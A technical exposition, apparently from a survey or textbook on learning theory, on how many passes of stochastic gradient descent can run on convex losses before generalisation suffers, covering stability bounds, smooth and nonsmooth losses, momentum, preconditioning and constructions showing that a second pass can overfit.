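A small example shows how the damage arises. Let each training example be a sign z, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the loss be zw + 0.005|w|, with the corner at zero rounded off. The signs average to zero over the population, so the population risk is about 0.005|w| and is minimised at w = 0. In about a third of samples of 10,000 examples, however, the average sign is more than 0.01 away from zero. The training loss then decreases without limit in one direction, and SGD moves that way by at least 0.005η per step on average. With η = 0.01, w is on average at least 5 away from zero after 100,000 steps, which makes the excess risk at least about 0.025. After a million steps, it is at least about 0.25.

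The main objection to the lower bound is that Zhang and colleagues let the parameter range over the whole real line and put no limit on the loss values. In the example, w has to travel 200 units before the excess risk reaches 1. If we know that w★ lies within distance 1 of the starting point, we can project w back into that interval, and the excess risk then never exceeds 0.005. More generally, with one parameter in a bounded interval, training loss and population risk stay within order 1/sqrt(n) of each other, so long training can do little harm. The theorem shows that the ηT/n term is unavoidable for unconstrained SGD, but not that long training ruins a model whose weights stay in a ball. With very many parameters, a ball can contain bad minimisers even for smooth losses, as in the earlier example with lists of random bits, although SGD that starts at zero never moves towards them there.

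In Hardt and colleagues' experiments, halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap, which fits the linear dependence on step size. The effect was clearest for a small image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset. These experiments used neural networks, which the convex proof doesn't cover.

### Faster rates when the best model has almost no loss

The proof so far needs a fixed L, which the squared loss lacks when the weights are unbounded. Lei and Ying removed this requirement by using the training loss itself to control the gradients. If a loss f is nonnegative and β-smooth, a gradient step of size 1/β lowers it by at least ‖∇f(w)‖²/(2β). The loss cannot fall below zero, so

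`‖∇f(w)‖² ≤ 2β f(w)`

An example that the model fits well therefore has a small gradient, and replacing it changes the run little. To use this, Lei and Ying replaced uniform stability with on-average model stability, which averages the squared distance between the two runs over training sets and choices of the replaced example. With T of order n and a step size of order 1/sqrt(T), they again obtained an excess risk of order 1/sqrt(n), now without assuming that the gradients are bounded.

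The gain is larger if F(w★) = 0, meaning that some model fits every example perfectly, as in linear regression with noiseless labels. With a constant step size η ≤ 1/(2β), each SGD step reduces the squared distance to w★ by at least ηf(w_t), where f(w_t) is the current loss on the drawn example. This squared distance starts at D², so the losses on the drawn examples add up to at most D²/η, however long SGD runs. After order n steps, the average training loss is of order 1/n. The squared distance between the two runs is also of order 1/n, and for a smooth loss these two bounds together imply that the gap is at most of order 1/n.

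So order n steps again suffice, but the excess risk is now of order 1/n instead of 1/sqrt(n). For 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, that is 0.0001 instead of 0.01. The same rate holds if F(w★) is of order 1/n. Hardt and colleagues' bound cannot give this rate, because it assumes the gradient has its full length L every time an example is reused. With F(w★) = 0, their bound is of order ηT/n + 1/(ηT), which is at least of order 1/sqrt(n) for any choice of ηT. The 1/n rate does not conflict with the coin problem, because even the best prediction there has a loss close to 1.

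No gradient method can guarantee a population risk that falls faster than 1/n. Zhang and colleagues give a problem in which an example's loss is w²/2 with probability 1/n and zero for every w otherwise. About 37% of training sets contain only zero-loss examples. On those sets, SGD that starts at w = 1 stays there, with a population risk of 1/(2n).

The effect of many passes is less clear in this setting. Lei and Ying's guarantee contains a term of order ηT/n², which would make it useless after n² steps of constant size. Zhang and colleagues' lower bounds match that growth only while ηT is at most of order n. For larger ηT, they conjecture that the growth comes from the proof and that the rate stays at 1/n. They proved this for problems with one parameter. For linear regression they give a bound of order 1/(ηT) + (log n)³/n, but (log n)³ is about 780 for n = 10,000, so the second term is useful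 only for much larger samples.

### Momentum, preconditioning and minimax problems

Plain SGD is rarely what practitioners run. Most add momentum, which carries earlier gradients over into later updates:

`m_t = μ m_(t−1) + g_t,   w_(t+1) = w_t − η m_t`

Here μ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. Over time, each gradient gets a total weight of 1 + μ + μ² + ... = 1/(1 − μ), which is ten for μ = 0.9. Hardt and colleagues suspected that momentum might speed up training but harm generalisation. In 2026, Lei and colleagues showed that the harm is limited for smooth convex losses. Their stability bound for Polyak's form of momentum, the one used here, is worse than the bound for plain SGD by a factor of at most order (1 − μ)^(−3/2), or about 32 for μ = 0.9.

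The rate on new data stays the same with momentum. For any T of at least order n/(1 − μ), a suitable step size gives an excess risk of order sqrt(F(w★)/n), or 1/n if F(w★) is below 1/n. The step size must shrink as T grows to keep ηT/(1 − μ) of order sqrt(n/F(w★)). This is the same balance as for plain SGD, after adjusting the step size for the extra weight momentum gives each gradient. The minimum T again comes from gradient noise in the optimisation bound. For 10,000 examples and μ = 0.9, it is of order 100,000 steps, compared with 10,000 without momentum. Nobody has shown that the extra factor of ten is necessary, but there is no evidence in this result that momentum saves steps here either.

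Attia and Koren had earlier built a smooth convex problem on which Nesterov's accelerated method becomes unstable exponentially fast, which seems to conflict with this. Lei and colleagues explain that the results differ because Nesterov's method there uses full-batch gradients and a momentum parameter that approaches 1, and because Attia and Koren measured the worst case over training sets instead of an average.

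Preconditioning multiplies each gradient by a fixed matrix P, usually to take longer steps in directions where the loss is flat. Vary, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension*, analysed it for with-replacement SGD on smooth, strongly convex losses. Up to constants, and for large enough T, the excess risk is at most

`1/T + 1/sqrt(nT) + 1/n`

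At T = n, all three terms equal 1/n, so order n steps are enough for the 1/n rate. If the constants were equal, ten passes instead of one would cut the sum from 3/n to about 1.4/n.

The constants depend heavily on P. In this analysis, the best P is the inverse of the loss's curvature matrix. A poor P shortens the steps in some direction where SGD still has to make progress, so the overall step size must rise, which amplifies the noise in every other direction. For one-pass SGD, Vary and colleagues proved that shortening the steps along one badly chosen direction by a factor ε can make the excess risk grow in proportion to 1/ε. A preconditioner can therefore keep the number of steps at order n but make the resulting model much worse.

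Order n steps can also suffice when a single update pushes the runs apart. Lei and Ying showed this for problems where the average training loss is convex but the losses on single examples may not be, such as training a classifier to rank positive examples above negative ones. A shared step may increase the distance between the runs, but on average over the random draw it multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 + β²η². With η of order 1/sqrt(T), the product of these factors over all T steps is bounded by a constant.

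The same reasoning works for minimax problems, which minimise the loss over one set of parameters w and maximise it over another set v. Adversarial training has this form, with v distorting the inputs to cause errors. Gradient descent ascent takes a downhill step in w and an uphill step in v. On the loss wv, each update with step size η rotates the pair (w, v) and stretches it by a factor of sqrt(1 + η²). With η = 1/sqrt(T), the total stretch after T steps is less than 1.65.

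*Generalization Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* (Zeng, Lei and Ying, 2026) extends this to two methods with biased gradient estimates. For a smooth loss that is convex in w and concave in v, both methods reach a risk of order 1/sqrt(n) when T is of order n and η is of order 1/sqrt(T). Risk here means how much either side could still gain on new data by changing its parameters.

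Both results have limitations. The first method estimates gradients from loss values alone, and the number of random probes it needs per step is proportional to the number of parameters. With a million parameters, order n steps therefore take about a million times n loss evaluations. The second method clips long gradients, but Zeng and colleagues set the clipping threshold at order G·sqrt(T), where G² bounds the average squared gradient length over the training set. When T is of order n, only a few of the n examples can have gradients that long at any one point, so the guarantee covers a method that rarely clips.

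## Nonsmooth convex losses: why the general guarantee for reused data takes about n^2 steps

The proof for smooth losses works because two runs of SGD never move farther apart when they take a step on the same email. They can move apart if the loss has corners, and the resulting stability guarantee reaches the statistical rate only after order n^2 steps. This count applies to convex Lipschitz losses in general. For a spam filter trained with the hinge loss, a different argument reduces it to about n.

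### How a corner pushes two runs apart

The hinge loss has a corner at y⟨w, x⟩ = 1. Two filters v and w that differ only along an email x of length 1 can put it on opposite sides of the corner, for example with y⟨v, x⟩ = 0.9999 and y⟨w, x⟩ = 1.0001. If SGD draws this email in both runs, it adds ηyx to v and leaves w unchanged. With η = 0.01, the distance between the filters grows from 0.0002 to 0.0098. The jump is about η however small the initial distance is. Under the logistic loss, the two gradients would differ by at most 0.00005, and the step would not move the filters further apart.

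Convexity still limits the damage. The gradients g_v and g_w of a convex loss at two points always satisfy ⟨g_v − g_w, v − w⟩ ≥ 0, with subgradients at corners. Expanding the square as in the smooth proof, the squared distance after a shared step is therefore at most

`‖v − w‖² + η²‖g_v − g_w‖² ≤ ‖v − w‖² + 4η²L²`

At worst, a shared step increases the distance between the two models as much as a move of length 2ηL perpendicular to the line between them. By Pythagoras, T such moves add up to a distance of 2ηL·sqrt(T), much less than 2ηLT. With a single parameter there is no perpendicular direction, and shared steps can never push the models more than 2ηL apart unless they were already further apart.

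Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, combined this growth with the effect of the swapped example. In the smooth case, only a draw of email 17 could increase the distance between the runs. Now the first draw of email 17 separates them, and after that any email can push them further apart. The resulting bound on the expected generalisation gap is

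`2L²η·sqrt(T) + 4L²ηT/n`

A bound of the same order holds for SGD that cycles through the examples in a fixed order.

Rounding can have a similar effect even on a smooth convex loss. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) considers SGD that rounds its parameters to fixed-point numbers. With two or more parameters, the rounding alone can push runs apart, and the instability during the first pass can then grow like T^2 instead of T.

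### The balance at n^2 steps

Adding the classical optimisation bound gives a bound on the excess risk of the averaged parameters:

`D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2 + 2L²η·sqrt(T) + 4L²ηT/n`

The noise term, ηL²/2, is always smaller than the corner term, 2L²η·sqrt(T). Up to constants, and with L = D = 1, the bound is therefore

`η·sqrt(T) + ηT/n + 1/(ηT)`

For this to be of order 1/sqrt(n), ηT must be at least of order sqrt(n), so that SGD gets far enough towards w★, and η·sqrt(T) must be at most of order 1/sqrt(n), to keep the corner term small. Dividing the first condition by the second shows that sqrt(T) must be at least of order n, so T must be at least of order n^2. The step size is then of order sqrt(n)/T, which is T^(−3/4) when T = n^2. The horizon ηT is still of order sqrt(n), as for smooth losses, but SGD takes n times as many steps to cover it, each n times smaller.

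For n = 10,000 and L = D = 1, the full bound gives:

| Steps T | Passes | Step size η | Distance term | Corner term | Reuse term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2 | 0.04 | 2.05 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.25 |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.000032 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.013 | 0.092 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.065 |

The top row uses the usual one-pass step size, and the others use T^(−3/4). The top row's total of 2.05 is useless, because two models in the unit ball cannot differ by more than 2 in loss. For the same step size and number of steps, the one-pass proof guarantees 0.01 if every example is fresh. After the equivalent of 10,000 passes, the stability bound is still more than six times that. With a better-tuned step size, Bassily and colleagues lower the guarantee to 4LD/sqrt(n), or 0.04, after n passes,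 but a single pass still gives the best guarantee on new data.

A decaying step size also requires at least order n^2 steps. The step sizes must add up to at least order sqrt(n), while the square root of the sum of their squares must be at most of order 1/sqrt(n). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their sum is at most sqrt(T) times that square root, so the number of steps T must be at least of order n^2.

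Running for more than n^2 steps does not weaken the guarantee if the step size η shrinks like 1/T. With η = sqrt(n)/T, the bound of Bassily and colleagues stays at order 1/sqrt(n) for every T beyond order n^2. They remark that no constant step size achieves the optimal risk beyond order n^2 steps, but this is true of the step size they use in that calculation, which is of order 1/sqrt(nT).

### The stability bound is tight, but that does not settle the risk

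For constant step sizes and enough parameters, Bassily and colleagues proved lower bounds on the distance between the two runs that match the upper bounds up to constant factors. A better stability analysis of plain SGD therefore cannot remove the corner term for the whole class of nonsmooth convex losses.

Their construction for SGD with replacement uses two kinds of example. An ordinary example has the loss max{0, w(1) − ν, ..., w(D) − ν}, where ν is tiny and D is now the number of coordinates involved. The loss of the special example decreases slightly as any of these coordinates increases. If the training set contains only ordinary examples, SGD that starts at zero never moves. If it contains one special example, the first draw of that example raises all D coordinates just above ν, where they tie for the maximum. Each later draw of an ordinary example then lowers one of the tied coordinates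 by η. With η = 0.01 and 10,000 coordinates, 10,000 of these draws leave every coordinate near −0.01, at a distance of about 1 from the run that stayed at zero.

The construction depends on SGD's exact starting point. Bassily and colleagues point out that a random starting point could keep SGD away from the tie, and they leave open whether similar lower bounds hold in that case. The construction also needs at least min(T, 1/η²) coordinates, which is 100 million for the last row of the table.

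The two final models are far apart, but they have almost the same loss on both kinds of example, so the instability does no harm here. But Vansover-Hager and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that n^2 steps are unavoidable for the general class from the second pass onwards.

### Losses between a corner and a smooth curve

Corners and smoothness are the two ends of a scale. A loss has a Hölder continuous gradient with exponent α, between 0 and 1, if for some constant C

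`‖∇f(v) − ∇f(w)‖ ≤ C‖v − w‖^α`

At α = 1, this condition is smoothness. At α = 0, it limits only how far the gradient can jump, so the loss can have corners. Raising the hinge loss to the power 1 + α gives a loss with exponent α.

Lei and Ying found that SGD with replacement reaches an excess risk of order 1/sqrt(n) after order n steps whenever α is at least 1/2. For smaller α, their guarantee takes order n^((2−α)/(1+α)) steps. Ignoring constants, three values for n = 10,000 are:

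| Exponent α | Order of steps | Steps | Step size η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^2 | 100 million | 0.000001 |
| 1/4 | n^1.4 | 398,000 | 0.00025 |
| 1/2 | n | 10,000 | 0.01 |

A loss with one parameter shows why the step count falls so quickly. Let f(w) = |w|^(1+α)/(1+α), whose gradient has size |w|^α. A step from w overshoots the minimum only if η|w|^α exceeds |w|, that is, when |w| is below η^(1/(1−α)). Each shared step therefore pushes the runs apart by at most about that distance. In Lei and Ying's analysis, T shared steps contribute order sqrt(T)·η^(1/(1−α)). At α = 0 this is η·sqrt(T), the corner term from before. At α = 1/2 it is η²·sqrt(T), which is 0.01 for 10,000 steps of size 0.01, already down to the statistical rate. Above 1/2, gradient noise sets the minimum number of steps, as it does for smooth losses.

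If some model fits every example perfectly, so that F(w★) = 0, more steps can give a better rate. Lei and Ying's guarantee is then of order n^(−(1+α)/2) after order n^(2/(1+α)) steps. For α = 1/2 and n = 10,000, this gives a risk of order 0.001 after about 215,000 steps. For α = 0, a perfect fit doesn't improve the guarantee, which stays at order 1/sqrt(n) after order n^2 steps.

Changing the loss slightly can also avoid the need for about n^2 steps. For the hinge loss, we can replace the corner with a short piece of parabola of width 0.005. This changes the loss by at most 0.0025 and makes it smooth with β = 200, so the proof for smooth losses allows step sizes up to 2/β = 0.01. After 10,000 steps of that size, the excess risk in the original hinge loss is at most 0.0225. Any convex Lipschitz loss can be smoothed similarly, but computing each gradient may then require solving a small optimisation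 problem.

### Linear predictors need only about n steps

SGD does not need n^2 steps for the email filter with the hinge loss, even if the loss's corner is not smoothed. The loss depends on w only through the score ⟨w, x⟩, so the earlier bound of 2LB/sqrt(n) on the generalisation gap applies. *Generalization Properties and Implicit Regularization for Multiple Passes SGM* (Lin, Camoriano and Rosasco, 2016) gives a short proof. Let the loss ℓ(⟨w, x⟩, y) have slope at most L in the score, let every x have length at most 1, and let w range over all vectors of length at most B.

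The proof first replaces the population risk with the average loss on a second, independent sample of n emails. Swapping the i-th email of one sample with the i-th email of the other does not change the distribution, so we can attach a random sign σ_i, +1 or −1, to each difference in loss. Taking the supremum over the ball of radius B then gives

`E sup [F(w) − F_S(w)] ≤ (2/n) E sup Σ σ_i ℓ(⟨w, x_i⟩, y_i)`

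Since the loss changes at most L times as fast as the score, a standard inequality allows us to replace each loss by L times the score. The best w then points along Σ σ_i x_i and has length B:

`(2L/n) E sup Σ σ_i⟨w, x_i⟩ = (2LB/n) E‖Σ σ_i x_i‖ ≤ 2LB/sqrt(n)`

The last inequality holds because the signs are independent. The cross terms in the squared length therefore average to zero, so the signed sum of n vectors of length at most 1 has an expected length of at most sqrt(n). For 10,000 emails, that is at most 100 instead of a possible 10,000. The proof doesn't use the number of parameters or the smoothness of ℓ.

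Suppose that SGD draws emails with replacement and projects the weights back into the ball after each step. Given the training set, the gradient on a random email is an unbiased estimate of ∇F_S, however often SGD has seen that email before. The classical bound of LD/sqrt(T) on the optimisation error therefore still holds. If the ball contains w★, the expected excess risk is at most

`2LB/sqrt(n) + LD/sqrt(T)`

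With L = B = D = 1, this bound is 0.03 after 10,000 steps and just over 0.02 after 100 million, where the general stability bound was 0.065. Two runs can still separate at the hinge's corner, but this no longer matters for the proof, because no model in the ball can have a large expected gap. Order n steps are also necessary, since the biased-coin problem is a case of linear prediction with absolute loss.

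The n^2 count therefore comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for every convex Lipschitz loss with any number of parameters, not from the hinge loss. In that general class, the gap over a ball can be of order sqrt(d/n) for d parameters, which is useless as a bound when d exceeds n. But with a small, fixed number of parameters, the gap is of order 1/sqrt(n) up to logarithmic factors, so about n steps are again enough, even if the loss is not linear in this sense.

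### What happens without projection

Projection requires a radius B, and the guarantee weakens if B is too large. With B = 10, the gap bound for the filter is 0.2. Many implementations do not project, so a proof has to limit the length of w another way.

For the hinge loss, SGD changes w only when y⟨w, x⟩ is below 1, so each step increases the squared length of w by at most 2η + η². At the usual horizon, ηT = 100, the length could reach about 14, and the gap bound would be 0.28. Lin and colleagues used a similar length bound, which grows like sqrt(ηT). For nonsmooth losses, their best trade-off takes only n^(2/3) steps and gives an excess risk of order n^(−1/3), up to a logarithmic factor, compared with n^(−1/2) for smooth losses. They suspected that better estimates of the length would improve the rate.

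Lei, Hu and Tang (2021) found such an estimate in *Generalization Performance of Multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent with Convex Loss Functions*. In their analysis, the squared length grows only to the extent that the current model has lower training loss than a fixed good model, w★. No model has lower expected loss on new data than w★, so any advantage in training loss comes from chance in the sample. For a model of length R, this advantage is at most of order R/sqrt(n). Over a horizon of sqrt(n), R² can therefore grow only to about R plus a logarithmic term, so R stays nearly constant.

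This restores the 1/sqrt(n) rate, up to a logarithmic factor, without projection, smoothness or a fixed bound on the gradients. It uses step sizes η_t = η_1·t^(−θ) with θ > 1/2, and clips predictions to the range of the labels. If a best model of finite length exists, the required T is of order n^(1/(2(1−θ))). Ignoring constants, for 10,000 examples this is about 12,000 steps with θ = 0.51, 100,000 with θ = 0.6 and 100 million with θ = 0.75. The last figure is n^2 again, but here it arises because the step sizes shrink so fast that their sum takes n^2 steps to reach sqrt(n), not because the loss has corners.

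Lei and colleagues use decaying steps because a large constant step size makes the length of w hard to control. Their guarantee holds with high probability, not just on average like the calculation with projection, but it includes an extra factor of log(n/δ)^(3/2), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, this factor is about 39, so the theorem shows how T should grow but gives no useful risk bound at this sample size.

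More steps can be necessary if no model of finite length attains the lowest risk, which can happen with infinitely many features. If adding a penalty λ‖w‖² raises the lowest achievable value by order λ^a, with a between 0 and 1, Lei and colleagues obtain a risk of order n^(−a/(1+a)), up to logarithms, after n^(1/((1+a)(1−θ))) steps. The case a = 1 includes problems where a best model exists. For a = 1/2 and θ just above 1/2, this is slightly more than n^(4/3) steps, or about 22 passes over 10,000 examples. The extra passes let w grow longer and approximate the target better.

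Additional assumptions can also improve the statistical rate. If the class of predictors is small enough and the losses of good models vary little around the loss of the best one, Lei and colleagues' rate approaches 1/n. The optimisation error must then also fall to about 1/n, which takes nearly n^2 steps with θ close to 1/2. The claim that linear predictors need about n steps therefore depends on the target being 1/sqrt(n).

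In experiments with the hinge loss, Lin and colleagues compared one pass, using a constant step size chosen on held-out data, with several passes at the fixed step size 1/sqrt(n), stopped early. On 32,562 examples from the Adult dataset, one pass misclassified 15.2% of the test examples and several passes misclassified 15.7%. On 49,990 examples from Ijcnn1, the figures were 1.5% and 4.7%. LIBSVM, a standard solver for support vector machines, did about as well as one pass on Adult (15.3%) but better on Ijcnn1 (0.9%). When Lin and colleagues trained on only 1,000 examples from Adult with the fixed step size, the test loss reached its minimum in fewer than 20 passes and then rose markedly. They did not project the weights onto a fixed ball, so the gap bound for such a ball does not rule out this rise.

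All these results for linear predictors assume that SGD draws examples with replacement. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open whether the rapid overfitting they found in general convex problems can also occur for linear predictors of bounded length. The calculation above rules this out for SGD with replacement and projection. Shuffled passes are harder to analyse because SGD cannot reuse an example until the next pass. The next gradient is therefore not an unbiased estimate of ∇F_S, and the bound on the optimisation error does not apply.

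## A second pass on a nonsmooth loss can undo the first

One pass of SGD reaches the statistical rate, an excess risk of order 1/sqrt(n), on every convex Lipschitz loss. Vansover-Hager and colleagues proved in 2025 that on some nonsmooth losses, a second pass with the same step size raises the excess risk to a constant that does not shrink as n grows.

### The risk from the second pass onwards

Their theorem concerns SGD that starts at zero, keeps its parameters in the unit ball and makes K passes over n examples, so that T = nK. For every step size η and every K from 2 to n^2, there is a convex 4-Lipschitz loss and a data distribution for which, with probability at least 1/2 over the training set, the excess risk is at least of order

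`min{η·sqrt(T) + 1/(ηT), 1}`

The problem has 512n + 1 parameters, or about 5.1 million for 10,000 examples. The bound holds for any order of the examples in each pass, including one fixed shuffle or a new shuffle every pass. It also holds whether SGD returns its last parameter vector or an average over the final part of the run.

The first term is the corner term from the stability bound for nonsmooth losses, and the second covers runs that have not moved far enough from the start. Up to order n^2 steps, the stability bound gives a matching upper limit. Ignoring constants, the worst-case excess risk for n = 10,000 is:

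| Passes | Steps T | Step size η | Worst-case excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 0.0006 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.00018 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1 million | 0.00003 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.02 |

From the third row on, η is T^(−3/4), which makes the two terms equal. Even with this choice, two passes are 17 times worse than one. Getting back to order 1/sqrt(n) takes order n^2 steps, by the same balance as in the stability guarantee. Multi-pass SGD therefore needs order n^2 steps on this class of losses, and a tighter proof could not reduce that.

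The constants in the lower bound are small. With n = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the two-pass construction gives an excess risk of about 0.025 for the last parameter vector and at least 0.006 for the average over the whole run. The one-pass guarantee for a 4-Lipschitz loss at this step size is 0.085, so the theorem does not prove that two passes do worse than the one-pass guarantee at this sample size. But the 0.006 bound stays the same as n grows, while the one-pass guarantee falls below it at about two million examples.

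For SGD with replacement, a similar bound holds once the run is long enough to have drawn every example, which takes about n log n draws. With 10,000 emails, that is about 92,000 draws, after which one email on average has still not come up. The theorem covers runs of at least 2n log n steps, with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2. It does not cover runs between n steps and that length.

### Feldman's function has minimisers that fail on new data

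The construction starts from a loss that Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, used to show that a model can minimise the training loss and still do badly. Each example is a list V of directions, and the loss penalises w for pointing too far along any direction on the list:

`f(w; V) = max{1/2, max over v in V of ⟨v, w⟩}`

The directions come from a fixed set U of unit vectors. Any two have an inner product of at most 1/2, so they are at least 60 degrees apart. A d-dimensional space can contain only d mutually perpendicular directions, but U can contain at least 2^(d/6) directions. Each example includes each direction in U independently with probability 1/2.

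Suppose w equals one of these directions, u. Its loss is 1 on every example that lists u and 1/2 on every other example, so its population risk is 3/4. The model w = 0 has a loss of 1/2 on every example, which is the minimum. The chance that none of n training examples lists u is 2^(−n), but U contains at least 2^n directions if d is at least 6n. With probability above 1/2, at least one direction is then missing from every training example. That direction has the lowest possible training loss and an excess risk of 1/4.

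The earlier example with lists of random bits needed 2^n parameters for the same effect, because each candidate had its own coordinate. Feldman's example needs 6n, or 60,000 for 10,000 samples.

SGD on Feldman's function alone never finds the bad direction if it starts at zero. Every w of length at most 1/2 has a loss of exactly 1/2 on every example, so the gradient at zero is zero and SGD never moves. Feldman left open whether a gradient method could reach a bad minimiser. Schliserman, Sherman and Koren (2024) explain in *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* that the bad minimiser did not seem reachable from a starting point chosen without knowledge of the data. They showed that full-batch gradient descent can reach one if the loss has an additional nonsmooth part.

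### How SGD reaches a bad minimiser

The additional part is a second loss term with a corner at the starting point. In its simplest form it is

`h(w) = max{0, −w(1), −w(2), ..., −w(d)}`

At w = 0, all these expressions tie for the maximum, so SGD may use the slope of any of them. If it uses the slope of the constant 0, it stays where it is. If it uses the slope of −w(i), it raises coordinate i by η.

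Suppose for now that whoever supplies the gradients remembers all the examples so far and can break these ties however they like. During the first pass, they always choose the zero slope, so SGD stays at w = 0. By the end of the pass, they know the whole training set and can look for a direction u (in this version of the construction, a vector of zeros and ones) that no training example lists. In the second pass, they raise the coordinates of w where u has a 1, until w points along u.

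No training example counteracts this. In each direction, 7/16 of the coordinates are 1, and any two directions share a 1 in at most 5/16 of the coordinates. When w points along u, its inner product with any other direction is therefore at most 5/7 of its inner product with u. Vansover-Hager and colleagues lower the threshold in Feldman's function from 1/2 to a value just high enough that the inner products with the other directions never exceed it. The training examples list only those other directions, so the Feldman part of their loss stays flat. Half of all new examples list u, and on those the inner product exceeds the threshold by up to 40%.

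The damage is of order η·sqrt(T) because steps along different coordinates are perpendicular. In the two-pass construction, SGD moves 768 coordinates at a time and finishes in about n/3 steps. For n = 10,000, 3,333 perpendicular steps of length 0.01 move the parameters about 0.58. In long runs SGD would run out of coordinates, so the term h gets extra corners where SGD can raise one coordinate while lowering another. The parameters then form a staircase that can keep growing for order n^3 steps.

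It remains to remove the helper with the memory, since a real gradient depends only on the current parameters and the current example. Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, solved this problem for full-batch gradient descent by storing the data in the parameters. The model gets one more parameter, x, and each possible example z gets its own code number a(z). A very weak extra loss, (γ/2)(x² − 2a(z)x), changes x at every step to

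`(1 − γη)x + γη·a(z)`

After several steps, x is a weighted sum of the code numbers, with smaller weights for older examples. If we choose the codes and γ suitably, every history of examples leads to a different x. The loss can then have a different slope for each history, because the current parameters encode the history. Since γ can be as small as we like, the extra term hardly affects the loss itself.

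Livni also removed the ties. There are finitely many possible examples, so SGD can visit only finitely many points, and one can build a convex loss that has the required slope at each of them. The loss is differentiable at those points, so there is only one possible slope at each, and the theorem does not depend on how the software handles corners.

### Why the first pass is safe

During the first pass, SGD's steps can't depend on which directions the remaining examples list. Suppose none of the first 9,990 of 10,000 examples lists a particular direction. The chance that the last ten don't list it either is 1 in 1,024. If SGD starts moving along such a direction early in the pass, about half of the new examples list it, and their gradients push the parameters back once the inner product exceeds the threshold. By the second pass, the parameters can depend on all 10,000 examples, so SGD can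 move along a direction that none of them lists.

For a similar reason, the one-pass proof stops working at the end of the pass. It is an online-to-batch argument, which turns a bound on the losses along a sequence of examples into a bound on new data. The first bound still holds when examples repeat, and it even improves. With L = D = 1 and η = 0.01, the average loss of w_t on the example at step t is at most 0.01 above that of w★ after one pass and at most 0.0075 above it after two. The step to new data relies on each loss being, on average, equal to the population risk of w_t. This is true in the first pass, because SGD has not yet used the email at step t, but in the second pass w_t already depends on that email. In the construction, the loss on the training examples is low in the second pass while the population risk rises.

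At this step size, the stability bound is far too large to explain the first pass, but from the end of the second pass it gives the correct order of the worst-case risk. Koren describes this as a change of regime, in which the bound on losses along the sequence explains the first pass and stability governs the later ones.

### What the result implies for practice

The theorem shows that a loss being convex and Lipschitz does not guarantee that a second pass at the usual step size is harmless. It gives much less reason to expect harm on a particular dataset, because the proof chooses a loss to suit the step size, the number of steps, the starting point and the way SGD averages its parameters.

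The construction also needs impossible numerical precision. Each example is a subset of at least 2^n directions, so identifying one takes at least 2^n bits, and x must have a different value for every possible sequence of examples. For n = 10,000, 2^n has more than 3,000 digits, while five million parameters in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic hold about 160 million bits. This precision may be avoidable, because Feldman also gave a version of his function with at most d/2 different examples, each of which a computer can evaluate in time proportional to d. The proof for multi-pass SGD does not use that version.

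Overfitting can occur even when there is no choice between good and bad minimisers. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, built a convex problem with 6n parameters on which, with probability at least 1/2, the training loss has a single minimiser, and both it and every model whose training loss is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum have constant excess risk. For 10,000 examples, that margin is about 0.000001. They acknowledge the objection that one bad problem tells us little about typical ones. They reply that methods such as one-pass SGD succeed on every convex problem, so an explanation of that success has to hold for the bad ones too. This is a good reason to study the worst case, though it doesn't show that the worst case is likely.

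Something similar does happen in online advertising. *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (2022) documents a "one-epoch phenomenon" in neural networks that predict whether a user will click on an advertisement. In the model behind Alibaba's display advertising, ranking quality on test data dropped sharply at the start of the second pass and again at the start of later ones. The drop also appeared with the simplest network and input features.

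These networks are not convex, and the likely cause is different. *Multi-Epoch Learning for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (2023) attributes the drop to the embedding layer, which stores a separate parameter vector for each value of an input feature. Many of these values are rare in the data. Resetting this layer at the start of every pass made several passes significantly better than one. The advertising models are evidence that quality can drop suddenly after one pass in practice, but they do not test the theorem.

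Other problems benefit from more passes. For linear regression, *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that one pass can be arbitrarily far from the statistical rate while many passes reach it. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass SGD in Stochastic Convex Optimization* concludes in its lay summary that theorists need new tools to explain why several passes so often appear to work. Anyone who wants a guarantee for a nonsmooth convex loss can stop after one pass, or smooth the corners as in the hinge-loss example, instead of running n^2 steps.

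### Partial second passes, smooth losses and linear predictors

Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open how quickly the risk rises during the second pass, since their bound applies only from the end of that pass. Their construction can be changed so that SGD moves larger blocks of coordinates and reaches the bad direction in m steps. After m steps of the second pass, the current parameters then have an excess risk of about η·sqrt(m)/16, as long as η·sqrt(2m) is at most 1. One step moves the parameters by at most ηL, so it raises the population risk by at most ηL². With η = 1/sqrt(n), and ignoring constants, the worst-case increase after m steps is therefore between sqrt(m/n) and m/sqrt(n). For 100 extra steps on 10,000 emails, that is between 0.1 and 1. The average of the parameters over the whole run gets worse more slowly, because most of its terms still come from the first pass.

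They also ask what happens with smooth losses when the parameters stay in a bounded set. The stability bound for smooth losses grows by only about 0.01 per pass when n = 10,000 and η = 0.01, so it becomes useless after around 100 passes rather than two. The upper bounds in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* hold for any number of passes, but only with a shrinking step size, and the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues applies only when a parameter can move arbitrarily far. Neither result covers a fixed step size in a bounded set.

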